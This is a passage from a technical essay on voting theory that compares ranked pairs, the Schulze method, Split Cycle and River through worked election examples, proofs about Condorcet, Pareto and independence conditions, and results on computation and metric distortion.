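The procedure also requires that no two links count as equally strong. If some margins are equal, Schulze first ranks all the links without ties, putting larger margins first. When links with equal margins start or end at the same alternative, he applies the method to the alternatives at their other ends and orders the links by the result. He then goes through the ballots in random order, placing a link that the voter agrees with above one with an equal margin that the voter disagrees with. He settles any remaining ties between links using a ranking of the alternatives, completed at random where the ballots leave ties.

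An election with 19 voters illustrates the second step. The links and their strengths are c→d 9, b→c 7, a→c 5, d→a 3, d→b 3 and a→b 1. The paths a→c→d→b and b→c→d→a both have strength 3, so the basic method elects both a and b. The equal links d→a and d→b start at the same alternative, so the procedure compares a and b directly. Alternative a wins, so the procedure treats d→b as stronger than d→a. The path from a to b is now stronger than the path from b to a, and the order is a > b > c > d.

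Schulze includes this step so that the method orders a group of clones as it would if they were the only alternatives. Without it, a path between two clones could run through alternatives outside the group and leave the two tied, even though one beats the other.

### Removing the weakest majorities

We can find the same relation without measuring any paths by removing the links one at a time, starting with the smallest margin, and checking which alternatives can still reach which others. P[x,y] is the margin of the link whose removal breaks the last path from x to y. So x ranks above y if a path from x to y remains after every path from y to x is broken.

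| Link removed | Margin | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| d→a | 1 | every alternative can still reach every other |
| c→d | 3 | a, b and c can no longer reach d, so d ranks above all three |
| b→a | 5 | b can no longer reach a or c, and c can no longer reach a |

After the third removal, a can still reach c and b, and c can still reach b, so the order is again d > a > c > b. In the four-alternative example, a and b tie because removing c→d breaks both the path from a to b and the path from b to a.

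If only the winner matters, after each removal we can also discard any alternative that another one can reach but that cannot reach it in return. In the 21-voter election, removing d→a eliminates no alternatives, and removing c→d eliminates a, b and c together. Discarding is safe because some other alternative has a stronger path to the discarded one than the discarded one has back, so the discarded one cannot win.

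In *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*, Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026) prove that a procedure of this kind always ends with exactly the Schulze winners, even when margins are equal. Their version starts from the pairwise vote counts, including minority votes, but they show that starting from the margins makes no difference. They also prove that the survivors of each round form the *Schwartz set* of the remaining links, which contains each alternative that can reach every alternative able to reach it. Schulze described this connection in 2003, but Goto and colleagues found no earlier formal proof.

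Goto and colleagues see the procedure as a new reading of Condorcet's proposal to drop the smallest majorities. They quote a passage in which Condorcet distinguishes a contradiction anywhere in the system of majorities from a contradiction in the part that decides which candidate is superior to all the others. On this reading, choosing a winner requires less consistency than producing a complete ranking, so the procedure need not resolve every cycle.

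The reading is plausible, but the procedure discards candidates along the way, which Condorcet's proposal does not mention. This step affects the result in the 21-voter election. Without it, removing the smallest majorities leaves both d and a undefeated, so the surviving links no longer show that d should win.

Goto and colleagues also sketch how to extend their procedure to produce a ranking, by applying it again within each group of alternatives that can all reach one another. They state that this ranking is complete whenever all the vote counts differ. The ranking therefore can't always match the basic Schulze relation, which leaves a and b tied in the four-alternative example.

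### Very large elections

Cubic growth is not a problem in an ordinary election, but with 18,000 alternatives the three loops perform nearly six trillion updates. According to Goto and colleagues, faster methods for computing strongest paths reduce the time for finding the winners from n³ to about n^2.69. The fastest algorithm they cite is from *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* by Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2021). It makes random choices as it runs, and its expected time is proportional to n²(log n)⁴. Because the input contains about n²/2 margins, there is little room for improvement beyond the logarithmic factor.

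The Schulze method's work can also be split among many processors. Csar and colleagues show that deciding whether a given alternative wins under the method is NL-complete. NL is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size, if it guesses correctly at each step. Enough processors working in parallel can solve any problem in NL very quickly. The corresponding problem for ranked pairs is P-complete, so it probably can't be solved as quickly in this way.

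The Schulze problem is in NL because a nondeterministic algorithm can check whether an alternative c wins using only logarithmic memory. For each rival, the algorithm guesses the strength w of the strongest path from c to that rival. It confirms that a path of that strength exists by guessing the path one alternative at a time, storing only the current position. It then checks that the rival has no path back to c stronger than w. A theorem of Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi implies that this last check also needs only logarithmic memory.

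The problem is also at least as hard as any other in NL. Csar and colleagues prove this by starting from the standard NL-complete problem of deciding whether a network of arrows contains a path from a to b. They turn the network into an election in which b has a path to every other alternative. The only link into a has margin 2, and all other links have margin 4. If a can reach b, it can reach every other alternative with strength 4, and no alternative can reach a with strength above 2, so a wins. If a cannot reach b, b ranks above a.

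These results concern the theoretical limits of parallel computing, so Csar and colleagues also wrote a program and timed it on Spotify's daily music charts for 53 countries in 2017. They treated each country's chart on each day as one voter, and used the top 150 or top 200 songs, for Europe alone or for all the countries.

| Data set | Songs | Voters | Links (millions) | Floyd–Warshall | New program, one core |
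|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, top 150 | 9,698 | 7,481 | 44.1 | 71 min | 26 min |
| Europe, top 200 | 12,250 | 7,481 | 70.7 | 143 min | 42 min |
| World, top 150 | 14,187 | 15,553 | 94.9 | 221 min | 64 min |
| World, top 200 | 18,407 | 15,553 | 159.6 | stopped after 5 hours | 105 min |

The new program took less than six and a half minutes for each data set on four machines using eight cores each. For the largest data set, this was at least sixteen times faster than on a single core.

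The single-core times measure different tasks, as Csar and colleagues acknowledge, because Floyd–Warshall ranks all the songs while their program finds only the winners. Much of the program's advantage comes from an initial test that eliminates any alternative whose largest defeat exceeds its largest victory. Such an alternative cannot win, because the opponent that defeated it by that margin has a path to it at least that strong, while every path back begins with one of the alternative's own, smaller victories. In the 21-voter election, the test eliminates b, whose largest victory is 5 and whose largest defeat is 17. In the Spotify data, it left 8 to 12 songs out of thousands.

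Other data may suit the program less well. In preliminary tests on artificial elections with far fewer links, it took longer to narrow down the alternatives, although the total times for 10,000 alternatives were comparable.

Csar and colleagues suggest finding the top k alternatives by running the program k times, removing the winners after each run. This is quick, but removing a winner also removes every path that passes through it, so the resulting list may not match the original Schulze relation. In the four-alternative example, a and b tie for second place, but a wins outright once d is removed.

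## Which comparisons both methods must respect

In the 21-voter election, ranked pairs gives a > c > d > b and the Schulze method gives d > a > c > b. The two orders differ only in where they place d. The margins force both methods to place a above c, c above b and d above b.

### Split Cycle defeats

Split Cycle, Holliday and Pacuit's voting rule, marks the link with the smallest margin in each cycle of majorities and deletes the marked links after all the cycles have been checked. Holliday and Pacuit call each remaining link a defeat, and the rule elects every alternative that suffers none. (Jobst Heitzig had described almost the same set of winners on a mailing list in 2004.) Since "defeat" can also mean any lost comparison, the remaining links are called *Split Cycle defeats* here.

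The weakest majorities in the three cycles of the 21-voter election are b→a, d→a and c→d. Split Cycle deletes all three, leaving d→b, c→b and a→c. It therefore follows the more drastic reading of Condorcet's proposal, in which every cycle loses its weakest majority even if another deletion has already broken that cycle.

We can find the same links without listing the cycles. Any cycle that contains x→y consists of that link and a path from y back to x. The link has the smallest margin in the cycle exactly when the path back is at least as strong as the link. So x→y is a Split Cycle defeat if its margin is greater than the strength of every path from y back to x. The table of strongest paths computed for the Schulze method already contains the numbers we need:

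| Link | Margin | Strongest path back | Strength | Split Cycle defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d→b | 17 | b→a→c→d | 3 | yes |
| c→b | 9 | b→a→c | 5 | yes |
| a→c | 7 | c→b→a | 5 | yes |
| b→a | 5 | a→c→b | 7 | no |
| c→d | 3 | d→b→a→c | 5 | no |
| d→a | 1 | a→c→d | 3 | no |

Split Cycle defeats can never form a cycle, because a link with the smallest margin in the cycle would not have survived. So at least one alternative suffers no Split Cycle defeat, and any such alternative is called *immune*. If a majority prefers y to an immune alternative x, there is a path of majorities from x to y, each at least as large as the majority for y over x. Döring and colleagues call this a "rebutting" path.

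In the 21-voter election, a and d are immune because the table contains a strong enough path from each of them to every candidate that beats it. Candidates b and c are not immune, because no path from b to d is as strong as d's margin of 17 over b, and even the strongest path from c to a is weaker than a's margin over c.

Split Cycle defeats do not amount to a ranking. Here a defeats c and c defeats b, but a does not defeat b and even loses to it head to head. To produce a ranking, ranked pairs and the Schulze method settle the remaining comparisons in different ways.

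### Why both methods respect them

The central result is that if x→y is a Split Cycle defeat, both methods place x above y.

As the discussion of stacks showed, ranked pairs overrules a link only if a path at least as strong leads from the link's loser back to its winner. If x defeats y under Split Cycle, there is no such path from y to x, so ranked pairs must place x above y.

For the Schulze method, the link x→y is itself a path from x to y, so P[x,y] is at least its margin. Because x→y is a Split Cycle defeat, its margin is greater than P[y,x]. Putting these together,

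P[x,y] ≥ margin of x→y > P[y,x],

so x ranks above y.

Holliday and Pacuit prove the corresponding result for winners, that everything either method elects is immune. The argument for a whole ranking needs no further assumptions, not even that the margins differ, so it holds for ranked pairs under every tie-break. It also holds for Schulze's completed order, which fills in ties but never reverses a comparison already made.

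Since both methods produce transitive rankings, they must respect chains of Split Cycle defeats as well. In the 21-voter election, a→c and c→b together place a above b under both methods, although 13 of the 21 voters prefer b to a. The common core therefore fixes a > c > b and requires d to stand somewhere above b. This leaves three of the 24 linear orders:

- a > c > d > b, the ranked pairs order
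- a > d > c > b
- d > a > c > b, the Schulze order

All three orders overrule b→a. The ranked pairs order also overrules d→a, and the Schulze order also overrules c→d. The middle order, which neither method chooses, overrules both d→a and c→d.

The core can also omit a pair that one method orders and the other leaves tied. In the four-alternative election with the Schulze tie between a and b, the link a→b has margin 2, but the path b→c→d→a has strength 4. So a→b is not a Split Cycle defeat, and the theorem allows ranked pairs to place a above b while the basic Schulze relation leaves them tied.

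### When the results must be the same

If the Split Cycle defeats and the chains they form order every pair, only one ranking is possible and both methods give it.

This always happens when there are no majority cycles and no tied pairs. A path from the loser of a link back to its winner would close a cycle, so no such path exists and every link is a Split Cycle defeat. The majorities form a linear order, which both methods return.

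The two methods also give the same ranking of three alternatives whenever the margins are all different and no pair ties. If the majorities form a cycle, the Split Cycle defeats are the two majorities that Condorcet's proposal keeps, so both methods give his ranking.

This agreement can fail when margins are equal. Suppose x beats y by 3, y beats z by 1 and z beats x by 1. Both smaller links disappear, leaving only x→y. Ranked pairs gives x > y > z or z > x > y, depending on the tie-break, while the Schulze method ranks x above y and leaves z tied with both. The possible winners are still x and z under both methods.

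With four alternatives, having all margins different no longer guarantees that the two methods produce the same order or even the same winner, as the 21-voter election shows. But if only one alternative is immune, it must win under both methods. By the theorem, both methods rank every other alternative below at least one that defeats it, so none of the others can come first.

The two methods can agree on the winner and still rank the other alternatives differently. Suppose all 21 voters add a new alternative e at the top of their ballots. Every other alternative now loses to e unanimously, so e is the only immune alternative and both methods put it first. No link leads into e, so no path between the other alternatives can pass through it, and each method orders them as it did before. Ranked pairs now gives e > a > c > d > b, and the Schulze method gives e > d > a > c > b. An organisation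 that appointed the winner as chair and the runner-up as deputy would get the same chair from both methods but a different deputy.

### Choosing among immune alternatives

When several alternatives are immune, ranked pairs and the Schulze method nearly always narrow them down to one. Holliday and Pacuit think a voting rule should not do this. Split Cycle elects all the immune alternatives and leaves the final choice to a runoff or a lottery.

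One of their objections is that an alternative should be ruled out only by another that beats it directly and decisively. In the 21-voter election, ranked pairs excludes d in favour of a, although more voters prefer d to a. The path a→c→d can be used to justify this to d's supporters, but they can reply that d has a stronger path back to a.

A further objection concerns new candidates. Suppose x would win without y, and x beats y head to head. Holliday and Pacuit argue that x should still win when y joins the election, a condition they call *stability for winners*. Ranked pairs violates it if we exchange some of the margins in the 21-voter election, as follows:

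| Link | d→b | c→b | b→a | a→c | d→a | c→d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 17 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Without b, the remaining links form a cycle in which c→d is the weakest, so ranked pairs elects d. With b present, ranked pairs accepts c→b and b→a and must then reject a→c. Every path from d to c used that link, so c→d is now accepted and c wins. Adding b therefore makes d lose, even though d beats b by 17. The Schulze method elects d with or without b here, but it violates the condition in other elections.

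Holliday and Pacuit used simulations to measure how often this happens when either method excludes an immune alternative. With seven candidates, 9 to 1,001 voters and every profile equally likely, more than half of the profiles in which the Schulze method narrowed the immune set contained a violation. For ranked pairs, the share was about 85% in tests with six or seven candidates and 55 or 101 voters. Both shares cover only elections in which narrowing occurred, so they do not measure how common violations are overall.

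The comparison is also less damaging than it looks, because such violations are hard to avoid. Holliday and Pacuit prove that, given another weak condition, no rule can both satisfy stability for winners and make ties vanishingly rare as the number of voters grows. A group that wants its ballots to decide the winner without a lottery or a second vote therefore has to accept a rule that sometimes violates stability. Agreeing to choose an immune alternative also doesn't determine which one to choose. In an election constructed by Döring and colleagues, three of the six alternatives are immune, and ranked pairs elects one of them while their River method elects another.

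### Prudence

Ranked pairs always returns one of the prudent orders described earlier. A method is *prudent* if no linear order could make the largest overruled majority smaller. Schulze traces this condition to Köhler's 1978 work and proves that his own method satisfies it. The common core implies that both methods are prudent.

The strength of a cycle is its smallest margin, and λ is the strength of the strongest cycle in the election. Every linear order must reverse at least one link in that cycle, and so must reverse a margin of at least λ. Links with margins above λ can't form a cycle, because its strength would exceed λ, so some linear order respects them all.

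Every link x→y with a margin greater than λ is a Split Cycle defeat, so both methods respect it. If a path from y back to x were at least as strong as the link, the two would form a cycle whose strength was the margin of x→y, which is impossible because that margin is greater than λ.

In the 21-voter election, the strongest cycle is a→c→b→a, with strength 5. Prudence therefore requires a ranking to respect the links with margins of 17, 9 and 7, which are exactly the three Split Cycle defeats. In other elections, the defeats also include smaller links. Tideman's example with 27 voters has three clones, w, x and y, in a cycle with margins of 9, 13 and 5, and each of them beats z by 3. The strongest cycle again has strength 5, so prudence does not require a ranking to respect the three victories over z. Although z loses to every other alternative, the order z > w > x > y is prudent, because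 the largest margin it overrules is 5. But no path leads from z to any other alternative, so all three victories are Split Cycle defeats, and both methods place z last. The theorem is therefore stronger than prudence, and it also implies the two methods' Condorcet and Pareto properties.

The Kemeny order can violate prudence. In the earlier variant of the 21-voter election, where c→d has margin 11 and d→a has margin 3, λ is still 5, but the Kemeny order overrules a→c, which has margin 7.

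### How far the winner can be from the best choice

The fact that every winner is immune also has a consequence in models where voters and alternatives are points in a space, such as a space of political opinions. Each voter prefers closer alternatives, and the best choice is the alternative with the smallest total distance from all the voters.

A voting rule uses the rankings but not the distances, so it may choose badly. Its *distortion* is the largest possible ratio of the voters' total distance from its winner to their total distance from the best alternative, taken over all rankings and all distances consistent with them. A distortion of 1 would mean the rule always chose the best alternative.

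No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, even with two alternatives. Suppose half the voters prefer x, the other half prefer y, and the rule selects x. The voters who prefer y might stand at y, while the others stand almost halfway from x to y. If x and y are 2 units apart, each pair of opposed voters adds about 2 + 1 = 3 to the total distance from x and about 0 + 1 = 1 to the total distance from y.

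*An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (Kempe, 2019) showed that the distortion of ranked pairs and the Schulze method has no fixed limit. With n alternatives, the distortion of both methods is at least (√2/2) × √n and at most 2√2 × √n plus terms that grow more slowly. Early work had conjectured that ranked pairs achieves the ideal value of 3, as *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) recounts, and this is true with up to four alternatives. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) disproved the general conjecture with a sequence of elections in which the distortion of both methods approaches 5.

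The upper bound needs two facts. The first is that if a fraction q of the voters prefer x to y, then the voters' total distance from x is at most 2/q − 1 times their total distance from y. The voters who prefer x are at least as close to x as to y, so the distance between x and y is at most twice their average distance from y. Each remaining voter is at most that distance further from x than from y. Adding up the distances gives the bound, and the factor is 3 for a bare majority.

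The second fact concerns a chain of ℓ alternatives in which at least half the voters prefer each one to the next. Kempe treats the search for the worst possible distances as a linear programming problem and obtains a factor of 2ℓ − 1, which is 3 for two alternatives and 5 for three. For long chains, this is much smaller than the factor of 3^(ℓ−1) obtained by multiplying by 3 at every step.

Let w be the winner under either method and o the best alternative. If o does not beat w, the factor is at most 3. Otherwise, let p be the fraction of voters who prefer o to w. Because w is immune, there is a path from w to o in which at least a fraction p of voters support each link.

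If p is at most 1 − 1/√(2n), then at least 1/√(2n) of the voters prefer w to o. By the first fact, the cost of w is less than 2√(2n) times the cost of o.

If p is larger, fewer than 1/√(2n) of the voters disagree with each link on the path. In a stretch of √(n/2) consecutive links, at most half the voters disagree with at least one link, even if different voters disagree with each. So at least half the voters prefer the first alternative in the stretch to the last. The path contains at most n alternatives, so about √(2n) stretches cover it, and the second fact again gives a factor of roughly 2√(2n).

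The proof uses only one property of the methods, the path that answers o, so it applies to every immune alternative, including the winners under Split Cycle and River.

Kempe's lower bound comes from elections in which such a path is long. One version has 12 voters and alternatives numbered 1 to 50. Eleven voters prefer 1 to 2, eleven prefer 2 to 3, and so on to 50, with ten voters taking turns as the one who disagrees. Those ten all prefer 50 to 1. But every link on the path from 1 to 50 has 11 votes, so both methods overrule the 10–2 majority, electing 1 and ranking 50 last. With the distances Kempe assigns, the voters' total distance from 1 is 118, while their total distance from 50, the best alternative, is only 20.

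The example shows a problem with measuring a path only by its weakest link. A path of 49 majorities counts as much as a single majority of the same size, although far fewer voters may prefer the path's first candidate to its last.

Other rules do better in the worst case. Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative with the most head-to-head victories, has distortion 5 however many alternatives there are. Munagala and Wang reduced this to about 4.236 with a new rule in 2019, and in 2020 Gkatzelis and colleagues found one that achieves 3, using more information than the pairwise counts. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a deterministic rule that uses only the pairwise counts and has distortion of at most 3.9312, and proves that no such rule can guarantee less than 3.1128. Since this rule uses the same information as ranked pairs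 and the Schulze method, the growth of their distortion with √n comes from how they use the pairwise counts. These results do not tighten Kempe's bounds for the two methods, which still differ by a factor of about four.

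## What the Condorcet and Pareto conditions guarantee

Both methods respect every Split Cycle defeat, meaning every majority with a margin greater than the strength of any path back. The conditions named after Condorcet and Pareto follow from this. Each has one version for the winner and another for the whole ranking:

| Condition | For the winner | For the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | An alternative that beats every other one is the only winner | It stands above every other alternative |
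| Condorcet loser | An alternative that loses to every other one never wins | It stands below every other alternative |
| Smith | Every winner belongs to the Smith set | Every member of the Smith set stands above every non-member |
| Pareto | A Pareto-dominated alternative never wins | If every voter prefers x to y, x stands above y |

In *The River Voting Method*, Döring, Brill and Heitzig list ranked pairs and the Schulze method among the rules that meet all four winner conditions. The ranking versions of these conditions are stricter. For example, the alternative vote never elects a Condorcet loser, because a Condorcet loser would lose the final head-to-head round. But a Condorcet loser can still reach that round and finish second, ahead of candidates who would beat it.

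Minimax has a similar gap for the Pareto condition. It never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative, but ranking all the alternatives by their worst defeats can violate the condition. If every voter ranks z > y > x, then x and y each lose unanimously to another alternative, so they tie for last place even though every voter prefers y to x.

### Majorities that lie on no cycle

If a link x→y lies on no cycle, no path leads from y back to x, so x defeats y under Split Cycle, however small the margin. Both methods then rank x above y. All three Condorcet conditions follow from this.

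A Condorcet winner has a link to every other alternative and no incoming links. A path that leaves it can never return, so none of its links lies on a cycle and it comes first. A Condorcet loser has only incoming links, so none of them lies on a cycle either, and it comes last.

Every member of the Smith set beats every alternative outside it, so no link leads from outside into the set. A link from a member to a non-member therefore cannot be part of a cycle, so both methods rank all members above all non-members.

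We can then remove the Smith set, find the Smith set of the remaining alternatives, and repeat until none are left. This divides the alternatives into ordered groups, where every member of an earlier group beats every member of a later one. If no pair ties, each group is either a single alternative or a set of three or more with a cycle running through all its members.

The Condorcet conditions determine the order of these groups but not the order within them. The 21-voter election has only one group, so all 24 linear orders meet the three conditions. One of them, b > a > c > d, places b above d even though 19 of the 21 voters prefer d to b. It also meets the Pareto condition, because no preference in the election is unanimous. The Split Cycle defeats rule out all but three of the 24 orders.

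### Unanimous preferences

Suppose all n voters prefer x to y. The link x→y then has margin n, the largest possible. A path from y back to x could be as strong only if all its links were unanimous too. Every voter would then rank each alternative on the path above the next, and therefore y above x, which contradicts their preference for x. Every path back therefore has strength less than n, so x→y is a Split Cycle defeat and both methods place x above y.

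We can also see this directly from the two procedures. Ranked pairs processes the unanimous links first. These links cannot form a cycle because every ballot agrees with all of them, so ranked pairs accepts them all under any tie-break. Under the Schulze method, P[x,y] = n and P[y,x] is smaller.

The argument still works if a few voters disagree. No voter's ranking can agree with every link in a cycle, so in a cycle of k links, at least n/k of the n voters must disagree with the same link. With m alternatives, a cycle has at most m links, so a majority of more than (m − 1)/m of the voters can never be the weakest in a cycle. Both methods must respect any majority of that size.

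The threshold is two thirds with three alternatives and three quarters with four. In the 21-voter election, a majority of at least 16 votes, such as the 19–2 majority for d over b, therefore cannot be overruled. No method that always produces a linear order can guarantee a lower threshold. If m voters submit the m rotations of one ranking, they create a cycle in which each majority has (m − 1)/m of the votes, and any linear order must contradict at least one of those majorities.

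The threshold approaches unanimity as the number of alternatives grows. With 50 alternatives it is 98%, so both methods could overrule a 10–2 majority in Kempe's example.

### Why the Condorcet conditions do not imply Pareto

Three voters can create a conflict between the two kinds of condition:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c > d |
| 2 | b > c > d > a |
| 3 | c > d > a > b |

All three voters prefer c to d. But a beats b, b beats c and d beats a, each by two votes to one, so the four alternatives form the cycle a→b→c→d→a. The Smith set therefore contains d. There is no Condorcet winner or loser, so a rule that elects d meets all three Condorcet conditions.

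A familiar committee procedure can elect d here, even though every voter prefers c to d. Suppose the committee votes first between b and c, then between the winner and a, and finally between that winner and d. The winners are b, a and d in turn. Yet this procedure always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. It also always elects a member of the Smith set, because once a member enters the voting, only another member can beat it.

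Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both place c above d, because c beats d by a margin of 3 and the path d→a→b→c has strength 1. Under the Schulze method and the neutral version of ranked pairs, a, b and c tie for first place.

### How a dominated alternative can change the winner

The Pareto condition prevents an alternative from winning if every voter ranks it below the same rival, but adding such a dominated alternative can still change which other alternative wins. *Independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives* requires the winners to stay the same when we remove a dominated alternative. Peter Fishburn studied this condition in 1973 under the name "reduction condition".

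A violation lets people manipulate the list of options. Döring and colleagues point out that anyone can take an existing alternative and propose a copy that is worse for everyone, such as the same design at a higher price on a building committee. Plurality voting is immune to this tactic because it counts only first places, and no voter ranks a dominated alternative first. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method are both vulnerable to it.

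For ranked pairs, take the following 22 ballots, which produce the margins in one of Döring and colleagues' counterexamples:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | b > a > c > d |
| 6 | c > d > b > a |
| 6 | d > b > a > c |
| 1 | b > a > d > c |
| 1 | b > d > a > c |
| 1 | b > d > c > a |

Every voter prefers b to a. Ranked pairs makes these decisions with and without a:

| Link | Margin | With a | Without a |
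|---|---|---|---|
| b→a | 22 | accept | – |
| b→c | 10 | accept | accept |
| a→c | 8 | accept | – |
| d→a | 6 | accept | – |
| c→d | 4 | reject: d→a→c already leads from d to c | accept |
| d→b | 2 | accept | reject: b→c→d already leads from b to d |

Adding a changes the order from b > c > d to d > b > a > c, moving d from last place to first. The new path d→a→c causes ranked pairs to reject c→d. This removes the path b→c→d, which had prevented ranked pairs from accepting d's narrow win over b.

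In this election, a is almost a clone of b, since 20 of the 22 voters rank a immediately below b. If the other two voters did the same, the margin of d→a would fall from 6 to 2, below the margin of c→d. Ranked pairs would then accept c→d, and b would win. Independence of clones therefore protects b against an exact clone, but not against a near-clone that two voters rank apart from b.

The Schulze method elects b with or without a, because the path b→c→d has strength 4 and the only link into b, d→b, has margin 2. Split Cycle elects only b when a is absent. Adding a makes d a winner too, because the path d→a→c cancels d's defeat by c.

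Döring and colleagues use a different election with five alternatives to show that the Schulze method also violates the condition. There are 64 voters, and all of them again prefer b to a:

| Link | b→a | e→a | c→e | e→b | b→c | d→a | a→c | c→d | d→b | d→e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 64 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The only link into d is c→d, so every other alternative's strongest path to d has strength 6. Without a, the strongest link out of d has margin 4, so d ranks last and the order is c > e > b > d. Adding a, which is dominated, creates the path d→a→c→e→b, whose weakest link has margin 8. Because 8 exceeds 6, d again moves from last place to first, and the order becomes d > c > e > b > a. Ranked pairs elects c with or without a.

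### River's extra rule

The River method, which Jobst Heitzig first described on a mailing list in 2004, avoids the problem by adding a single rule to ranked pairs that allows each alternative at most one accepted defeat. The winner is the only alternative with no accepted defeat at the end.

In the 22-voter election, River accepts b→a and b→c. It then skips a→c and d→a, because c and a each already have a defeat. No accepted path leads from d to c, so River accepts c→d, and it finally rejects d→b. So b wins, as it does without a.

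Döring and colleagues prove that this works in general. Suppose y dominates x and all margins are different. River considers y→x first and accepts it. Now suppose x beats some other alternative z. Every voter who prefers x to z also prefers y to z, so y beats z by at least as much. Since the margins differ, River considers y→z before x→z, and one of three things happens:

- It accepts y→z. Then z has a defeat, and River later skips x→z.
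- It skips y→z because z already has a defeat. Then it later skips x→z too.
- It rejects y→z because a path of accepted links leads from z to y. Together with y→x, this path leads from z to x, so x→z would close a cycle and River rejects it.

So x never gets an accepted victory, and its only accepted defeat is by y. Removing x changes none of the other decisions. Ranked pairs differs in the first case, because accepting y→z does not stop it from accepting x→z. In the 22-voter election, it accepted both b→c and a→c, and accepting a→c allowed d to overtake b.

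When margins are equal, the proof also requires a tie-break that considers y→z before x→z whenever y dominates x, such as sorting equal links by one voter's ranking. Döring and colleagues also relax the requirement that everyone prefer y to x. They require only that y does at least as well as x against every other alternative, and that the margin of y→x is at least as large as every other margin involving x. The weaker condition matters in large electorates, where one contrary ballot is enough to prevent Pareto dominance. The failure of ranked pairs does not depend on unanimity either, since the decisions in the 22-voter example would be the same if b→a had any margin above 8.

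With n alternatives, River accepts exactly n − 1 links, which form a tree with the winner at its root. If a majority prefers some alternative to the winner, the tree contains a single path from the winner to that alternative, which can be used to answer the majority's objection. Ranked pairs may accept up to n(n − 1)/2 links, and finding a suitable path among them can require a computer.

River's tree identifies a winner but does not provide a reliable ranking of the other candidates. In the 21-voter election, River accepts d→b, skips c→b, accepts a→c and b→a, rejects c→d and skips d→a. The resulting tree is the chain d→b→a→c, so River elects d, as the Schulze method does. Reading the chain as a ranking would put b above c, although c→b is a Split Cycle defeat with margin 9. A group that needs a complete ranking therefore can't simply replace ranked pairs or the Schulze method with River.

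For single-winner elections, River is a serious option instead of ranked pairs or the Schulze method. It is the only known rule that always elects an immune alternative and satisfies independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives. In preliminary simulations, Döring and colleagues found that River agreed with ranked pairs and with the Schulze method more often than those two agreed with each other.

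### Alternatives outside the Smith set

Both methods satisfy a related condition, *independence of Smith-dominated alternatives*, under which removing an alternative from outside the Smith set never changes the winners.

No link leads into the Smith set from outside, so a path between two members cannot pass through a non-member. Under the Schulze method, removing a non-member therefore leaves the strongest paths between members unchanged. Ranked pairs rejects a link between two members only if it would form a cycle with accepted links between members, so removing a non-member doesn't change which of these links it accepts. If some margins are equal, the tie-break must keep the remaining links in their original order.

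The same reasoning applies to every group in the sequence described above. Removing an alternative can change the order within its own group but not within any other. An organisation that uses the full ranking can therefore ignore withdrawals from one group when it compares members of another.

Neither Pareto dominance nor Smith dominance implies the other. In the 22-voter election, b Pareto-dominates a, but the cycle a→c→d→a keeps a in the Smith set. Conversely, a Condorcet loser is outside the Smith set, but no alternative Pareto-dominates it if at least one voter ranks it first.

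Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives also limits when a dominated alternative can affect the winner. Suppose someone adds x, a worse copy of y. Any alternative that beats y also beats x, by at least as much. If y is outside the Smith set, every member of the set beats y and therefore x, so x is also outside the set and cannot affect the winner. If y is a Condorcet winner, it beats x and remains one. Adding x can therefore change the winner only if y is already part of a majority cycle at the top.

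Schulze lists a weak form of independence from Pareto-dominated alternatives among the properties of his method. Goto and colleagues define a weaker form, which applies only when every other alternative dominates the removed one, so that every voter ranks it last. They show that the Schulze method satisfies this condition and that removing a Condorcet loser never changes the method's winners.

Their argument for Condorcet losers incorrectly claims that a Condorcet loser cannot belong to the Schwartz set of a graph that includes minority votes. If one voter ranks the Condorcet loser first, that alternative has an arrow to every other alternative and therefore belongs to the set. The conclusion still holds because a Condorcet loser is always outside the Smith set. An alternative that every voter ranks last is also a Condorcet loser, so both results follow from independence of Smith-dominated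 alternatives and apply equally to ranked pairs.

Under the Schulze method, adding x, a worse copy of y, also can never help y against its other rivals. If a path from y to a rival passes through x and then z, the direct link from y to z is at least as strong as the link from x to z. The copy therefore cannot strengthen y's paths to its rivals, although it may strengthen their paths to y. Under Borda's points rule, adding x can help y. If every voter places x immediately below y, y gains a point from every ballot, while each rival gains one only from voters who rank it above y.

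Ranked pairs can also reward the original. Suppose every voter prefers b to a, and the other margins are:

| Link | e→a | b→c | a→c | d→a | c→d | e→c | d→e | b→d | e→b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

In this example, b's supporters can win under ranked pairs by proposing a, an option that every voter considers worse than b. Without a on the ballot, ranked pairs accepts b→c, c→d and e→c, so it must reject d→e. It then accepts b→d and e→b, which gives the order e > b > c > d. With a on the ballot, it rejects c→d because of the path d→a→c. It can then accept d→e and b→d, which form a path from b to e, so it rejects e→b. The order becomes b > d > e > a > c.

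## What the shared conditions rule out

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method lack four properties that many people might want in a voting rule. Under both methods, adding an alternative can reverse the order of two others, even if every voter considers the new one worse than an option already on the ballot. Two separate electorates can agree on a result that changes when their ballots are combined. Voters can also get a worse result by voting than by abstaining, or a better one by voting dishonestly. Some of these failures follow from the Condorcet conditions, and others affect almost every voting rule.

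### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires the order of x and y to depend only on how each voter ranks x against y. In the 21-voter election, both methods place a above b, although 13 voters prefer b to a. Suppose every voter moves c and d to the bottom of the ballot and keeps a and b in the same order. Then b still beats a by 13–8 and beats c and d unanimously, so it is the Condorcet winner and both methods rank it first. Both methods therefore violate IIA, because the order of a and b has reversed without any voter changing how they rank the two.

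The same change works for any pair in any election. If all the other alternatives move to the bottom of every ballot, whichever of the two has a majority over the other becomes the Condorcet winner. A rule that ranks Condorcet winners first and satisfies IIA must therefore follow the majority on every pair, which is impossible when the majorities form a cycle.

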